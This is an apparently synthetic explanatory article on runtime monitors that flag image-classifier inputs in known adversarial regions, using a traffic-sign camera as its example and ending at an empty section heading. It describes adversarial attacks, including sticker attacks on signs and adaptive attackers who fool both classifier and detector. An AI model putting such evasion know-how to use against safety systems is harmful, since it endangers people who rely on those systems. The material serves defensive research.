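# Runtime monitoring of image classifiers for inputs in known adversarial regions

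## Adversarial regions and what a monitor can see

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "stop sign" or "banana". It makes mistakes on blurred or unusual pictures, as people do, but it can also fail on a picture that looks clear if someone has changed the pixels. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that the classifier gives it a wrong label that a person would not give.

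A runtime monitor observes a deployed model's inputs, internal values or outputs and flags possible problems. Some monitors check each incoming image against stored descriptions of inputs that fool the model. Others use a detector, which scores how likely an input is to be adversarial even if no stored description covers it.

Suppose a camera behind a car's windscreen sends images of traffic signs to a classifier at 30 frames a second. Each frame is 224 × 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, so it contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The next frame arrives about 33 milliseconds later. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of 15 leading car brands in the United States and found that at least 13 use windscreen cameras to recognise signs. Commercial systems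 generally use an object detector, which locates the sign as well as naming it, but this example covers only the naming.

### From pixels to a label

A frame of 150,528 numbers is a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The network processes that point in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before, using weights set during training, and passes the results through a simple function. The values of the neurons in one layer for a given input form an activation vector. The last layer produces one score per label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score.

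An image classifier might give a stop sign the scores 6.1 for "stop", 2.3 for "speed limit" and 0.4 for "give way". A standard conversion called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one, giving "stop" about 0.97. After an attacker alters the frame, the scores might be 3.0, 5.0 and 0.4. The classifier's answer is then "speed limit" with a softmax value of 0.87, so the output is still well formed and the confidence is high.

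The highest-score rule divides the space of possible frames into classification regions, one for each label (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017, *Classification regions of deep neural networks*). The boundary between two labels *i* and *j* is the set of points where their scores are equal, *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) − *f<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) = 0. An attack moves a frame across such a boundary without visibly changing the picture.

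### Measuring how far an image has moved

A distance measures how much an altered image differs from the original. If a grey image of three pixels changes from 100, 150 and 200 to 104, 147 and 200, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the changes are 4, −3 and 0. The L-infinity distance is the size of the largest single change, which is 4. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, √(4² + 3² + 0²) = 5.

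L-infinity and L2 distance can rank the same two alterations differently. Changing all three pixels by 4 gives an L-infinity distance of 4 and an L2 distance of about 6.9, while changing one pixel by 6 gives a distance of 6 on both measures. The three-pixel change is therefore smaller by L-infinity but larger by L2.

The perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), is the largest change an attacker is assumed to make, measured by a stated distance. Researchers often write it as 4/255 or 8/255, meaning four or eight grey levels when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. For the sign camera, an L-infinity budget of four grey levels lets the attacker shift each of the 150,528 values by up to four, for an L2 distance of up to 1,552. If no value is near either end of the scale, each has nine possible settings, so one original frame has roughly 10<sup>143,640</sup> permitted variants. That is too many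 to list individually, but a description of the whole region might cover them.

### Why adversarial examples come in regions

An adversarial region is a connected set of inputs, all or nearly all of which fool a given model in the same way. Such regions exist because a network's operations are continuous, so its scores vary continuously with its input.

The altered stop sign above gets the wrong label, "speed limit", by a margin of 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0 over the next best label. Suppose that changing the frame by one grey level, in L-infinity distance, changes the difference between the scores for "speed limit" and any other label by at most 0.4. Then every frame less than 2.0 / 0.4 = 5 grey levels away also gets the label "speed limit". In general, if the margin is *m* and the score differences change by at most *K* per unit of distance, every input less than *m*/*K* away gets the same label.

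A frame that has only just crossed the boundary has a margin near zero and therefore a tiny guaranteed neighbourhood. Cameras record pixel values as whole numbers, so a neighbourhood with a radius below one grey level contains no other frame the camera could produce.

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) traces how measurements led researchers to picture large, locally continuous adversarial regions instead of the low-probability "pockets" they had first assumed, which ordinary sampling would almost never hit. Tabacof and Valle made one such measurement in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015), using two classifiers of handwritten digits and OverFeat, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each classifier, they generated 125 adversarial images, added random noise at many strengths, and classified the results again, 100 times per setting.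 Moving the images out of the wrong class entirely took noise considerably stronger than the distortion that had put them there, especially with OverFeat. The unaltered originals were even more stable under noise.

Random noise is a weak test, however. Fawzi and colleagues found, on two small networks, that the boundary near an image is almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, and that the network is much more sensitive to noise along those few. A hundred random perturbations can easily miss them, so an image that stays misclassified under noise of a certain strength may still have correctly classified neighbours at that distance. This is why the definition includes "nearly all". A certified region is one where a verifier, a program that proves properties of networks, has shown that the model gives the wrong label at every point. The region store holds the region descriptions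 that the monitor checks at run time.

### Pockets and protrusions

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Global Robustness Verification Networks*, distinguish two shapes of adversarial region. An isolated pocket is a small region of wrongly labelled inputs that is not connected to the rest of that label's region. A protrusion is a part of a neighbouring class's region that extends into inputs that a person would label differently.

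For their exact definitions, they first divide the input space into pieces, one for each pattern of active and inactive neuron groups, and record which pieces touch. They then enclose a piece, or a connected group of pieces, in the smallest L-infinity ball centred on its centre of gravity. A connected group is a small isolated component if the radius of its ball is below a chosen limit *R*. A piece outside any such component is a protrusion if its class fills less than a chosen share *r* of the ball around it. For example, in two dimensions, a spike ten units long and one wide has a ten-by-ten square as its ball. If nothing else in the square has the same label, the class fills 10 of the 100 units of area, or 0.1, so the spike is a protrusion if *r* = 0.2.

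Sun and colleagues applied this to a purpose-built network on digit images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. The label "2" had a single connected component, and the misread "4" that they traced lay in a protrusion. Sixteen inputs are far fewer than the 150,528 in a 224 × 224 RGB image, but work on larger networks suggests a similar picture. Fawzi and colleagues searched CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, for paths between an ordinary image and an adversarial one with the same assigned label. Their algorithm tries the straight line, moves the midpoint back into the class if it falls outside, and repeats this on each half. It found a path for all 1,000 pairs, so the adversarial images they tried were connected to the main region of the wrong label.

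Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested whether decision regions have holes. They drew closed loops through images with the same label and tried to fill each loop with a surface that stayed within the class. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops across six ImageNet classifiers, at a resolution of half a grey level. So a boundary close to an image does not mean that the classes are fragmented. However, the loops ran between images from the standard ImageNet validation set, so this search would miss a separate part of a region that contained none of the sampled images.

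Theory rules out islands only for some network designs. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that pyramidal networks, whose hidden layers are no wider than the input, can generally produce only connected class regions. For networks with several hidden layers, the proof also requires an activation function that can output any real number, which excludes the common ReLU function because its output is never negative. Many image networks are also wider than their input. ResNet-50, for example, has 802,816 values after its first layer, compared with 150,528 in a standard input image. Protrusions therefore seem to be the usual case, but islands are possible.

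The shape of an adversarial region affects how it can be stored. A pocket is bounded on every side, so a description can enclose all of it. A protrusion connects to a region where the same label is correct, so its description needs a cutoff. On the sign camera, a spike of inputs classified as "speed limit" extends among the stop signs and joins the genuine speed-limit signs at its base. If the cutoff is too near the tip, the monitor misses attacks, while a cutoff too near the base makes it flag genuine speed-limit signs.

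### Where a monitor can sit

A monitor placed before the model has access only to the pixels. It can look a frame up in the region store before the network runs, and it can measure simple properties such as brightness and contrast. It has no information about how the network will respond, so unless a stored region provides the answer, it cannot distinguish an alteration that fools the model from an equally large one that is harmless.

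A monitor has more information to use if the operator can access the network's activations. The tool *Prophecy* (2025) extracts rules that link neuron values to correct or incorrect answers. At run time, it counts how many rules of each kind a new input satisfies across the layers. It labels the network's answer "correct" or "incorrect" by majority, or "uncertain" if there is a tie.

After the classifier produces its output, a monitor has the label and usually the scores. It can check whether the top score is unusually low or unusually close to the second-highest. This works even without access to the model's internals, but the altered stop sign, with its score of 0.87, would pass many such checks.

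The remaining position is across the query stream, where a stateful monitor compares each query with earlier ones instead of judging it alone. In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) built monitors that store past input-output pairs and raise an alarm when two close inputs have received different labels. The monitor returns all the earlier inputs that conflict with the new one for a person to inspect. It cannot determine which of the conflicting labels is wrong, and two close frames on either side of a legitimate class boundary would also trigger an alarm.

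A monitor can combine measurements from the input, the activations and the output. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) monitors eight numbers per image: the mean and spread of the pixels, three summaries of the activations, and three of the output (the top softmax value, its lead over the runner-up, and how evenly the values are spread). For each label, it records each number's normal range on clean images. It flags an image when any of the eight numbers falls outside the range for the label the model assigned. A successful attack changes the label, so the monitor compares the image with the ranges for a class it does not belong to.

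### Four attackers

Which position is useful depends on the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers by what they can do and what they know. An attacker needs control of the test data to perturb inputs at run time, and query access to send inputs and read the answers. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has little or none, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the monitor and tries to fool both it and the classifier, counts as white-box in this scheme.

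| Attacker | What the attacker knows | Position that could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Replays a known adversarial image | That this image fools the model; perhaps nothing else | Before the model, by a match in the region store |
| Queries an API repeatedly | The labels or scores that come back | Across the query stream |
| Places an object before the camera | Often only similar public models | On the activations or after the output; across successive frames if the label jumps |
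| Adaptive attacker | The model and the monitor | None dependably; the query stream if the attacker has to practise on the live system |

The sign camera is most exposed to an attacker who uses a physical object, such as a sticker on a sign. Wang and colleagues saw no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack method and car model, although an attack that did work could work every time. Sateesan and Dushku note that adaptive attackers have repeatedly got past detectors that researchers proposed.

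### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and coverage

The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. As fractions:

- detection rate = adversarial inputs flagged / all adversarial inputs tested
- false-alarm rate = benign inputs flagged / all benign inputs tested

Sateesan and Dushku measured how often their monitor flagged clean and adversarial images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It flagged 1.03% of 8,000 clean images, or about 82. They then ran two standard attacks on 4,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and an attacker unaware of the monitor, and counted only the attacks that changed the predicted label. PGD, which takes many small steps, succeeded on 3,339 images, and the monitor flagged 16.1% of them, or about 540. FGSM, which takes a single step,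 succeeded on 3,233, and the monitor flagged 1.3%, or about 42. This is close to the rate for clean images, so a flag does little to distinguish FGSM images from clean ones.

Neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate means much without the other, since a monitor that flags everything detects every attack. The number of inputs also matters. The sign camera produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1.03% would mean about 1,100 false flags an hour.

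Coverage is the share of the attacks a system will actually meet that its stored regions or detectors catch:

- coverage = attacks caught / all attacks met in operation

A detection rate is measured on attacks that a tester chose, but coverage depends on the attacks that attackers use. If half the successful attacks on a system resembled the PGD test and half the FGSM test, the coverage of the monitor above would be (16.1% + 1.3%) / 2 = 8.7%. If all of them came from an untested method, operators could not infer coverage from the two detection rates. Operators can only estimate coverage, because the monitor does not log the attacks it misses.

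### How monitoring differs from robust training and verification

Robust training changes the model itself, typically by including adversarial examples with their correct labels in the training data. It reduces failures but does not eliminate them. Gupta and colleagues ran their monitors on strong and weak models from a public robustness benchmark, with deliberately altered images mixed into the input. The robustly trained models gave conflicting labels to near-identical images less often than the others, but still did so in every adversarial test.

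It is an open question whether better training could remove adversarial examples altogether. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes results showing that every classifier has adversarial examples when the images are artificial ones generated from a bell-curve distribution by a smooth mapping, but that they are not inevitable when the images of each class are concentrated enough. Avoiding them requires the volume each class occupies to shrink exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, at a rate that depends on the perturbation budget.

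Verification takes place before deployment and leaves the model unchanged. A verifier can prove, for example, that no alteration within four grey levels changes the label of a particular stop-sign image. This is a stronger guarantee than any monitor can provide, but it covers only images that close to the original, and the next frame from the road will almost certainly not be one of them. Proofs about every possible input are much harder, and Gupta and colleagues point out that verification methods usually do not scale to large and complex models.

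A monitor checks only the inputs that occur, so it has nothing to flag if no frame falls into an adversarial region, however many such regions the model has. The size of the network also matters less, at least for a monitor that looks only at inputs and outputs. Gupta and colleagues ran their monitor alongside a network of 366 million parameters and, in another test, on images of about 150,500 values, the size of the sign camera's frames. But the monitor does not correct labels, so the stop sign remains labeled "speed limit" until some other part of the car acts on the flag.

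## Computing adversarial regions before deployment

An operator has to fill the region store before the monitor can match inputs against it. The method that takes the least computation is to collect adversarial images and draw a ball around each one. Another method, which takes more computation, is to put a box around known adversarial images and shrink it until a verifier can prove that the model mislabels everything inside. Preimage approximation starts from the wrong label and works backwards to the inputs that produce it. Researchers developed the last two methods, which both rely on verifiers, to compute regions for analysing or attacking networks. Using these methods in a monitor is an application of that work.

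### Collected examples with a radius

An operator can run standard attacks on their own classifier and save every altered image it mislabels. Each saved image also needs a radius, because a monitor that matched only exact images would miss a copy that differed by a single grey level. The monitor flags any input within that radius of a saved image.

The guaranteed radius *m*/*K* for the altered stop sign was 5 grey levels, assuming that the score differences change by at most *K* = 0.4 per grey level. The true *K* of a large network is hard to compute, and a cautious overestimate makes the radius too small to be useful. If the operator can prove only that *K* is at most 40, the radius falls to 0.05 grey levels and the ball contains no other frame. The practical alternative is to pick a larger radius and test random images from the ball.

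Random tests can miss a part of the region where the model is mostly right. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) built 24 regions of rotated, rescaled and sheared handwritten digits. They accepted a region if at least 90% of the sampled images fooled the classifier, and on average 95.5% did. They then sampled a smaller box in the corner nearest the original image, with sides a tenth as long. In 14 of the 24 regions, fewer than half of the images in that corner were adversarial, and in 9 none were. With three parameters, the corner takes up 0.1³ = 0.001 of the region's volume, so a thousand random samples would include about one from it. A monitor's errors matter most in this corner, because ordinary frames are more likely to fall near the original image than anywhere else in the region.

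A large enough sample does give a statistical guarantee. If less than a share *R* of a region is adversarial, the chance that *n* random samples all turn out adversarial is below *R<sup>n</sup>*. Requiring that chance to be at most δ gives

*n* ≥ ln δ / ln *R*.

For *R* = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this is 4.605 / 0.01005, or 459 samples. The formula does not depend on the number of pixels. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) uses this test in a method called RF-ProVe. RF-ProVe trains decision trees on labelled random inputs, takes the boxes in which every training sample has the wanted output, and keeps a box only if all of the fresh samples have that output too.

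An operator could apply the same test to a ball around a collected example, which would take 459 runs of the classifier. The guarantee only covers 99% of the ball's volume, so the remaining 1% could still be the corner nearest the original. It also applies to one region at a time. If an operator tested 10,000 balls that all fell short of 99%, they could expect up to 100 to pass.

### Shrinking a box until the proof succeeds

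Dimitrov and colleagues developed a method called PARADE to avoid unproved corners. They wanted stronger attacks: a single adversarial image often fails against a defence that classifies many noisy copies and takes the most common label, but an image in the middle of a large adversarial region is more likely to succeed. PARADE works on one source image and one wrong label at a time:

1. Run attacks on the source image and fit the smallest box around the adversarial images they produce.
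2. Use a verifier to compute a linear function *L*(*x*) = *a*·*x* + *b* that is never above the margin of the wrong label, anywhere in the box.
3. Find the smallest value of *L* in the box. If it is zero or more, the proof is complete.
4. Otherwise, shrink the box by linear programming and go back to step 2.

The margin here is the wrong label's score minus another label's score. The verifier computes a bound for each of the other labels, and PARADE uses the bound with the lowest minimum. That minimum is easy to find because *L* is linear. *L* is smallest when each pixel value is at the lower end of its range if its coefficient is positive, and at the upper end if its coefficient is negative.

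Let *l<sub>j</sub>* and *u<sub>j</sub>* be the lower and upper ends of the new box for value *j*. The linear program maximises the total width, Σ(*u<sub>j</sub>* − *l<sub>j</sub>*), while keeping the new box inside the old one and the minimum of *L* over the new box at least −*p*. The allowance *p* is a fraction *c* of the current shortfall, so if *c* is one third, each round removes two thirds of the shortfall.

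An image with two pixels is enough to show the procedure. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> be the pixel values, counted in grey levels from the lower corner of the box. The network has a single ReLU neuron, with output max(0, *x*<sub>2</sub> − 5), and the margin of "speed limit" over "stop" is

*g*(*x*) = *x*<sub>1</sub> − 4 max(0, *x*<sub>2</sub> − 5) + 11.

Suppose the attacks produce adversarial images in which both values range from 0 to 10. The starting box then contains 11 × 11 = 121 images with whole grey levels, and 103 of them have a positive margin.

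In the first round, the verifier replaces the neuron's bent output with a straight line that is never below it. Between 0 and 10, that line is *x*<sub>2</sub>/2, which gives *L*(*x*) = *x*<sub>1</sub> − 2*x*<sub>2</sub> + 11. The minimum of *L* is −9, at *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 10, so the proof fails. With *c* = 1/3, the next box must raise the minimum to −3. Lowering the top of *x*<sub>2</sub> by one level raises the minimum by 2, while raising the bottom of *x*<sub>1</sub> by one level raises it by only 1. The linear program therefore changes only the top of *x*<sub>2</sub>, lowering it from 10 to 7.

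The second round uses a tighter line. For *x*<sub>2</sub> between 0 and 7, the neuron's output is at most 2*x*<sub>2</sub>/7, so *L*(*x*) = *x*<sub>1</sub> − 8*x*<sub>2</sub>/7 + 11. The minimum is now 0 − 8 + 11 = 3, which is positive, so the model mislabels all 11 × 8 = 88 images in the box.

With *c* = 0, the first round would have lowered the top of *x*<sub>2</sub> to 5.5 and ended with 66 images. The smaller cut does better because the verifier's bound becomes more accurate as the box shrinks, but it takes more rounds. In one of the handwritten-digit experiments, raising *c* from 0.45 to 0.85 increased the number of proved regions from 25 to 44 out of 46, and the average time from 264 to 871 seconds.

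Dimitrov and colleagues compared PARADE with uniform shrinking, which moves every side of the box inwards by the same amount. They used the first 100 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and of CIFAR-10, and counted a region as a success if it held more than 1,000 images.

| Network | PARADE: regions proved | PARADE: median images per region | Uniform shrinking: regions proved | Uniform shrinking: median images |
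|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 53 of 53 | 10<sup>121</sup> | 41 | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| MNIST, smaller convolutional | 32 of 32 | 10<sup>494</sup> | 31 | 10<sup>339</sup> |
| MNIST, larger convolutional | 28 of 29 | 10<sup>137</sup> | 15 | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional | 44 of 44 | 10<sup>486</sup> | 28 | 10<sup>360</sup> |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional | 36 of 36 | 10<sup>573</sup> | 26 | 10<sup>380</sup> |

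On the larger CIFAR-10 network, each region took about two minutes on a 16-core processor. PARADE can also build regions from rotations, changes of scale and similar distortions, using a box with three or four dimensions, one for each kind of distortion, instead of one for each pixel value. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, PARADE proved all 29 regions for a mix of rotation, scaling and shearing, in about 23 minutes each.

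Dimitrov and colleagues describe their larger CIFAR-10 network, which has about 62,000 neurons, as near the limit of what verifiers could then handle quickly and precisely. ResNet-50's first layer alone outputs more than ten times as many values. They name scaling to ImageNet as the main obstacle to practical use.

### Working backwards from the wrong label

The preimage of a label is the set of all inputs to which the network gives that label. For the sign camera, a region store should contain exactly the permitted variants of a stop-sign image that are in the preimage of "speed limit".

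In *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023), Forets and Schilling describe how to compute a preimage exactly by inverting the network one layer at a time. For a ReLU network, the preimage is a union of polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces. If the network has *k* layers of *n* neurons, there can be up to about 2<sup>*kn*</sup> polyhedra, because each neuron is either on or off. For two layers of ten neurons, that is about a million. Marzari and colleagues note that the exact problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Recent work such as *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) therefore still relies on approximations.

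*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) showed how to compute a set that lies entirely inside the preimage, called an under-approximation or inner approximation. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to sets that contain the whole preimage, called over-approximations or outer approximations.

Let *C* be the box of permitted inputs and *t* the wrong label. For every other label *j*, the margin is *g<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) = *f<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) − *f<sub>j</sub>*(*x*). A verifier computes two linear functions that enclose each margin everywhere in *C*:

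*L<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) ≤ *g<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) ≤ *U<sub>j</sub>*(*x*).

The approximations are then

- inner: all *x* in *C* with *L<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every *j*
- outer: all *x* in *C* with *U<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every *j*

Wherever the lower function is at least zero, the margin is too, so every point in the inner set gets the wrong label. Wherever the margin is at least zero, the upper function is too, so the outer set contains every adversarial point. Each inequality is linear, so both sets are polytopes (bounded polyhedra).

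A single polytope is usually a poor fit, and PREMAP improves it with a branch-and-refine loop:

1. Compute the polytope for the whole box *C*.
2. For each piece so far, estimate by random sampling how far the volume of the polytope is from the volume of the true preimage. Pick the piece with the largest gap.
3. Split that piece in two and compute a new polytope for each half.
4. Repeat until the union of the polytopes reaches a target, such as 90% of the preimage's volume, or until time runs out.

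An operator can stop the loop at any point and still have a valid inner or outer approximation. The loop uses sampling only to choose a piece, so errors in the estimates do not affect the proof.

A split can cut the range of one input value, but halving every dimension of a *d*-dimensional box gives 2<sup>*d*</sup> pieces, too many for images. PREMAP can instead split on a neuron, separating the inputs that activate it from those that don't. In each piece, the neuron's output is a linear function of its input, so the verifier no longer has to approximate it.

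In the two-pixel example, the first bound was *L*(*x*) = *x*<sub>1</sub> − 2*x*<sub>2</sub> + 11. The points of the original box where this bound is positive form an inner approximation with 91 images, compared with 88 in PARADE's box, because a polytope can have a slanted edge. Splitting the neuron at *x*<sub>2</sub> = 5 gives a margin of *x*<sub>1</sub> + 11 below the split and *x*<sub>1</sub> − 4*x*<sub>2</sub> + 31 above it. Both expressions are exact, so the two pieces together contain all 103 adversarial images.

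An outer approximation requires a line that is never above the neuron's output. A flat line at zero qualifies and gives *U*(*x*) = *x*<sub>1</sub> + 11, which is positive everywhere, so the outer approximation is the entire box of 121 images. The line *x*<sub>2</sub> − 5, which has slope one, also qualifies and happens to give exactly the right set. PREMAP adjusts such slopes automatically to bring the approximation's volume closer to the preimage's.

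Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with an exact method on a network with two inputs and two layers of ten neurons. For each of four labels, the exact method took about 52 or 53 minutes, while PREMAP took about one second to compute an inner approximation with at least 92% of the true volume. On handwritten digits, the time and number of polytopes PREMAP needed rose quickly with the perturbation budget. At a budget of 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, it covered the whole preimage with two polytopes in 3 seconds. At 0.09, it needed 563 polytopes and about six minutes to cover three quarters of the preimage.

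### Patches on traffic signs

PREMAP had trouble with convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, because they have many more neurons to split. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduces a faster version, PREMAP2. It prioritizes splitting neurons whose straight-line bounds are least accurate, and draws new samples when a piece has too few left.

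PREMAP2 and PREMAP were compared on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs, at 32 × 32 pixels. An attacker could change the pixels in a rectangular patch, from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels in size, to any colours. On a network with three convolutional layers and a ten-minute limit, PREMAP2 reached 90% of the preimage's volume in 70% of cases, compared with 36% for PREMAP. Patches near the centre of the picture, where the sign is, were harder than patches near the edge.

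These results do not apply directly to a region store, because the preimage in the patch tests was the set of patches that leave the label *correct*. An operator could in principle store everything outside an outer approximation of that set, since the model must mislabel all of it, but there may be nothing outside the approximation to store. PREMAP2 stops refining an outer approximation once its volume is at most 1.1 times that of the preimage. If 5% of the possible patches fool the model, the set of all possible patches already meets that target, so PREMAP2 stops without locating any of the 5%.

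Targeting the wrong label directly makes more sense, but random sampling may then find no adversarial inputs. PREMAP2 starts with 10,000 random samples by default. If one patch in a million produces the wrong label, there is a 99% chance that none of the samples does, which leaves the loop with nothing to guide it. An operator could avoid this by starting from a small box around adversarial images that attacks have already found, as PARADE does.

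The closest precedent for a monitor is another of Björklund and colleagues' experiments, on a small network with two inputs and an extra output for "outlier". They computed inner and outer approximations of the set of inputs that the network accepts as normal. Inputs outside the outer approximation are certified outliers, inputs inside the inner one are certified non-outliers, and the rest are undecided. The computation took under ten seconds in total, but for only two inputs, whereas a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528.

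### Choosing between inner and outer approximations

The two-pixel example shows what each kind of description would do in a monitor.

| Stored description | Images flagged | Adversarial images missed | Correctly labelled images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARADE's box | 88 | 15 | 0 |
| Inner approximation, no split | 91 | 12 | 0 |
| Inner approximation, one split | 103 | 0 | 0 |
| Outer approximation, flat line | 121 | 0 | 18 |

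An inner approximation gives few false alarms and more misses. The model always gives the stored wrong label to a frame inside it, so the flag is justified even if the frame got there by chance. The one exception is when the perturbation budget is so large that a person would agree with the stored label for some images in the region.

An outer approximation, by contrast, flags every frame in the box *C* that gets the stored wrong label, but it also flags some frames that the model labels correctly. These false alarms add up as the store grows. If each of 1,000 outer regions flagged one benign frame in a million, and the regions did not overlap, the camera would raise about 108 false alarms an hour.

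For the sign camera, inner approximations are the better default because a match is reliable enough to act on. Outer approximations are more useful for a first check that sends suspicious frames on to a slower test. An operator who can run both gets the three-way result from the outlier experiment. The region's shape also affects the run-time check. A box takes less computation than a polytope with slanted faces, which requires a sum over all the pixel values for each face.

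### How far verifiers had come by 2026

Both PARADE and PREMAP depend on the verifier, so better verifiers make larger regions possible. The main public comparison of verifiers is an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that eleven teams took part and that α,β-CROWN came first. PREMAP2 computes its bounds with methods from the same family as α,β-CROWN, so it can benefit from improvements to those methods.

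The 2026 benchmarks include a vision transformer and VGG-16, which was designed for photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, the same resolution as the sign camera's. But a competition task is a much smaller job than building a region store. Each task is to decide whether one property holds for one set of inputs within a time limit. PARADE has to repeat such a query every time it shrinks the box, and PREMAP may need hundreds of pieces for one image. Ladner and colleagues still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem.

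Other work in 2026 improved speed more than size. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) reports large speedups over an older exact approach, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents tighter bounds for networks whose outputs change only slowly with the input. On those networks, the new bounds beat strong verifiers that split the problem into pieces, even without splitting it themselves. An operator who plans to certify regions therefore has a reason to train such a network. Its smaller *K* also makes the guaranteed radius around a collected example larger.

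The competition also showed that a proof may not hold for the deployed model. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but a computer rounds at every step, and two programs can round differently. Ladner and colleagues point out that inputs extremely close to a boundary may change classification from rounding alone. For a region store, a simple precaution is to require the minimum of *L* to be slightly above zero, so that rounding in the camera's software cannot invalidate the proof.

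### Why volume is the wrong measure

A region of 10<sup>573</sup> images is still a vanishing share of the images available to an attacker. The perturbation budget for the larger CIFAR-10 network was 0.008, or 0.008 × 255 = 2.04 grey levels. Each value can therefore take about five settings: the original one, and one or two levels in either direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the ball around it holds about

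5<sup>3,072</sup> ≈ 10<sup>2,147</sup> images.

The region's share of the ball is 10<sup>573</sup> / 10<sup>2,147</sup> = 10<sup>−1,574</sup>. A million such regions around the same image would together hold at most 10<sup>−1,568</sup> of the ball. But almost any region looks negligible in this many dimensions. Even a box that allowed four of the five settings for every value would hold only (4/5)<sup>3,072</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−298</sup> of the ball.

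Volume measures how often a uniformly random image would land in the region, but attackers do not pick images at random. If 80 out of 100 attacks on a system replay images that lie in the store, the store's coverage is at least 80%, whatever its volume. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a successful defence can exist only if ordinary data are concentrated in an exponentially small part of the input space. Nearly all of the volume may therefore have little to do with the images a classifier receives.

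A box's large volume can also overstate how many new attacks it would catch. PARADE's linear program maximises the sum of the widths, and Dimitrov and colleagues note that this can fix a few pixels at a single value while most others keep a wide range. Suppose ten values are fixed, and a new attack on the same source image matches each of them independently with probability one half. Only one attack in 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 could then fall in the box, even if the box allowed the full permitted range for the other 3,062 values.

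A more useful test is to run the attacks again from new starting points and count how many of the resulting images fall in a stored region. For a monitor, this count matters more than the exponent, but Dimitrov and colleagues do not report it because their purpose did not require it.

PREMAP2 offers another option, which is to weight the samples. If *w*(*x*) is larger for inputs that an attacker is more likely to use, the share of likely attacks that a set *T* contains is approximately

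Σ *w*(*x*) over samples in *T* / Σ *w*(*x*) over all samples.

Björklund and colleagues weighted their samples to favour patches no brighter than the rest of the picture, because a real sticker in a dark scene would be dark too. The estimate becomes unreliable if a few samples have most of the weight. They checked for this with the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², and suggested caution when it is below about 1% of the actual number of samples. If 20 out of 2,000 samples share all the weight equally, the effective size is 20, which is at that limit. An operator would also have to guess the weights, and the coverage estimate will be wrong if the guess about attackers is.

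### One source image and one set of weights

Every PARADE region for pixel changes lies within the perturbation budget of one source image. The 36 regions on the larger CIFAR-10 network came from 25 images, with a separate region for each wrong label the attacks could produce. These regions don't cover attacks on any other image, even one that shows the same object.

This is a serious restriction for a camera. As the car approaches a stop sign, the sign moves and grows in the picture. A shift of one pixel can change the values along its edges by far more than two grey levels, so the ball around one frame will almost never contain the next. Computing a region for every frame is also impractical. At two minutes per region, the 108,000 frames in an hour would take 150 days, even for images of 32 × 32 pixels.

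Stored regions of this kind therefore work best against attackers who resend a known digital image, perhaps with small changes. Regions built from rotations and changes of scale cover more viewpoints, but only within the tested range (2.5 degrees for rotation and 10% for scale in the CIFAR-10 experiment above). An operator who controls training can also plant known regions in the model instead of searching for ones that arose by accident.

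A certified region also depends on the exact weights of the model, because the verifier computes *L* from them. Suppose retraining changes the weight of the neuron in the two-pixel example from 4 to 6. At *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 7, the margin is now 0 − 12 + 11 = −1. The model labels that image correctly as "stop", but the old box still contains it, so the monitor would raise a false alarm. Compressing the model or changing how the software rescales frames can have the same effect.

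After any such change, the operator has to treat the old regions as unproved, but they may still be good starting points. If most of a box remains adversarial, the operator can rerun the verifier on it and continue shrinking it without repeating the attacks.

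## Planting known regions in the model

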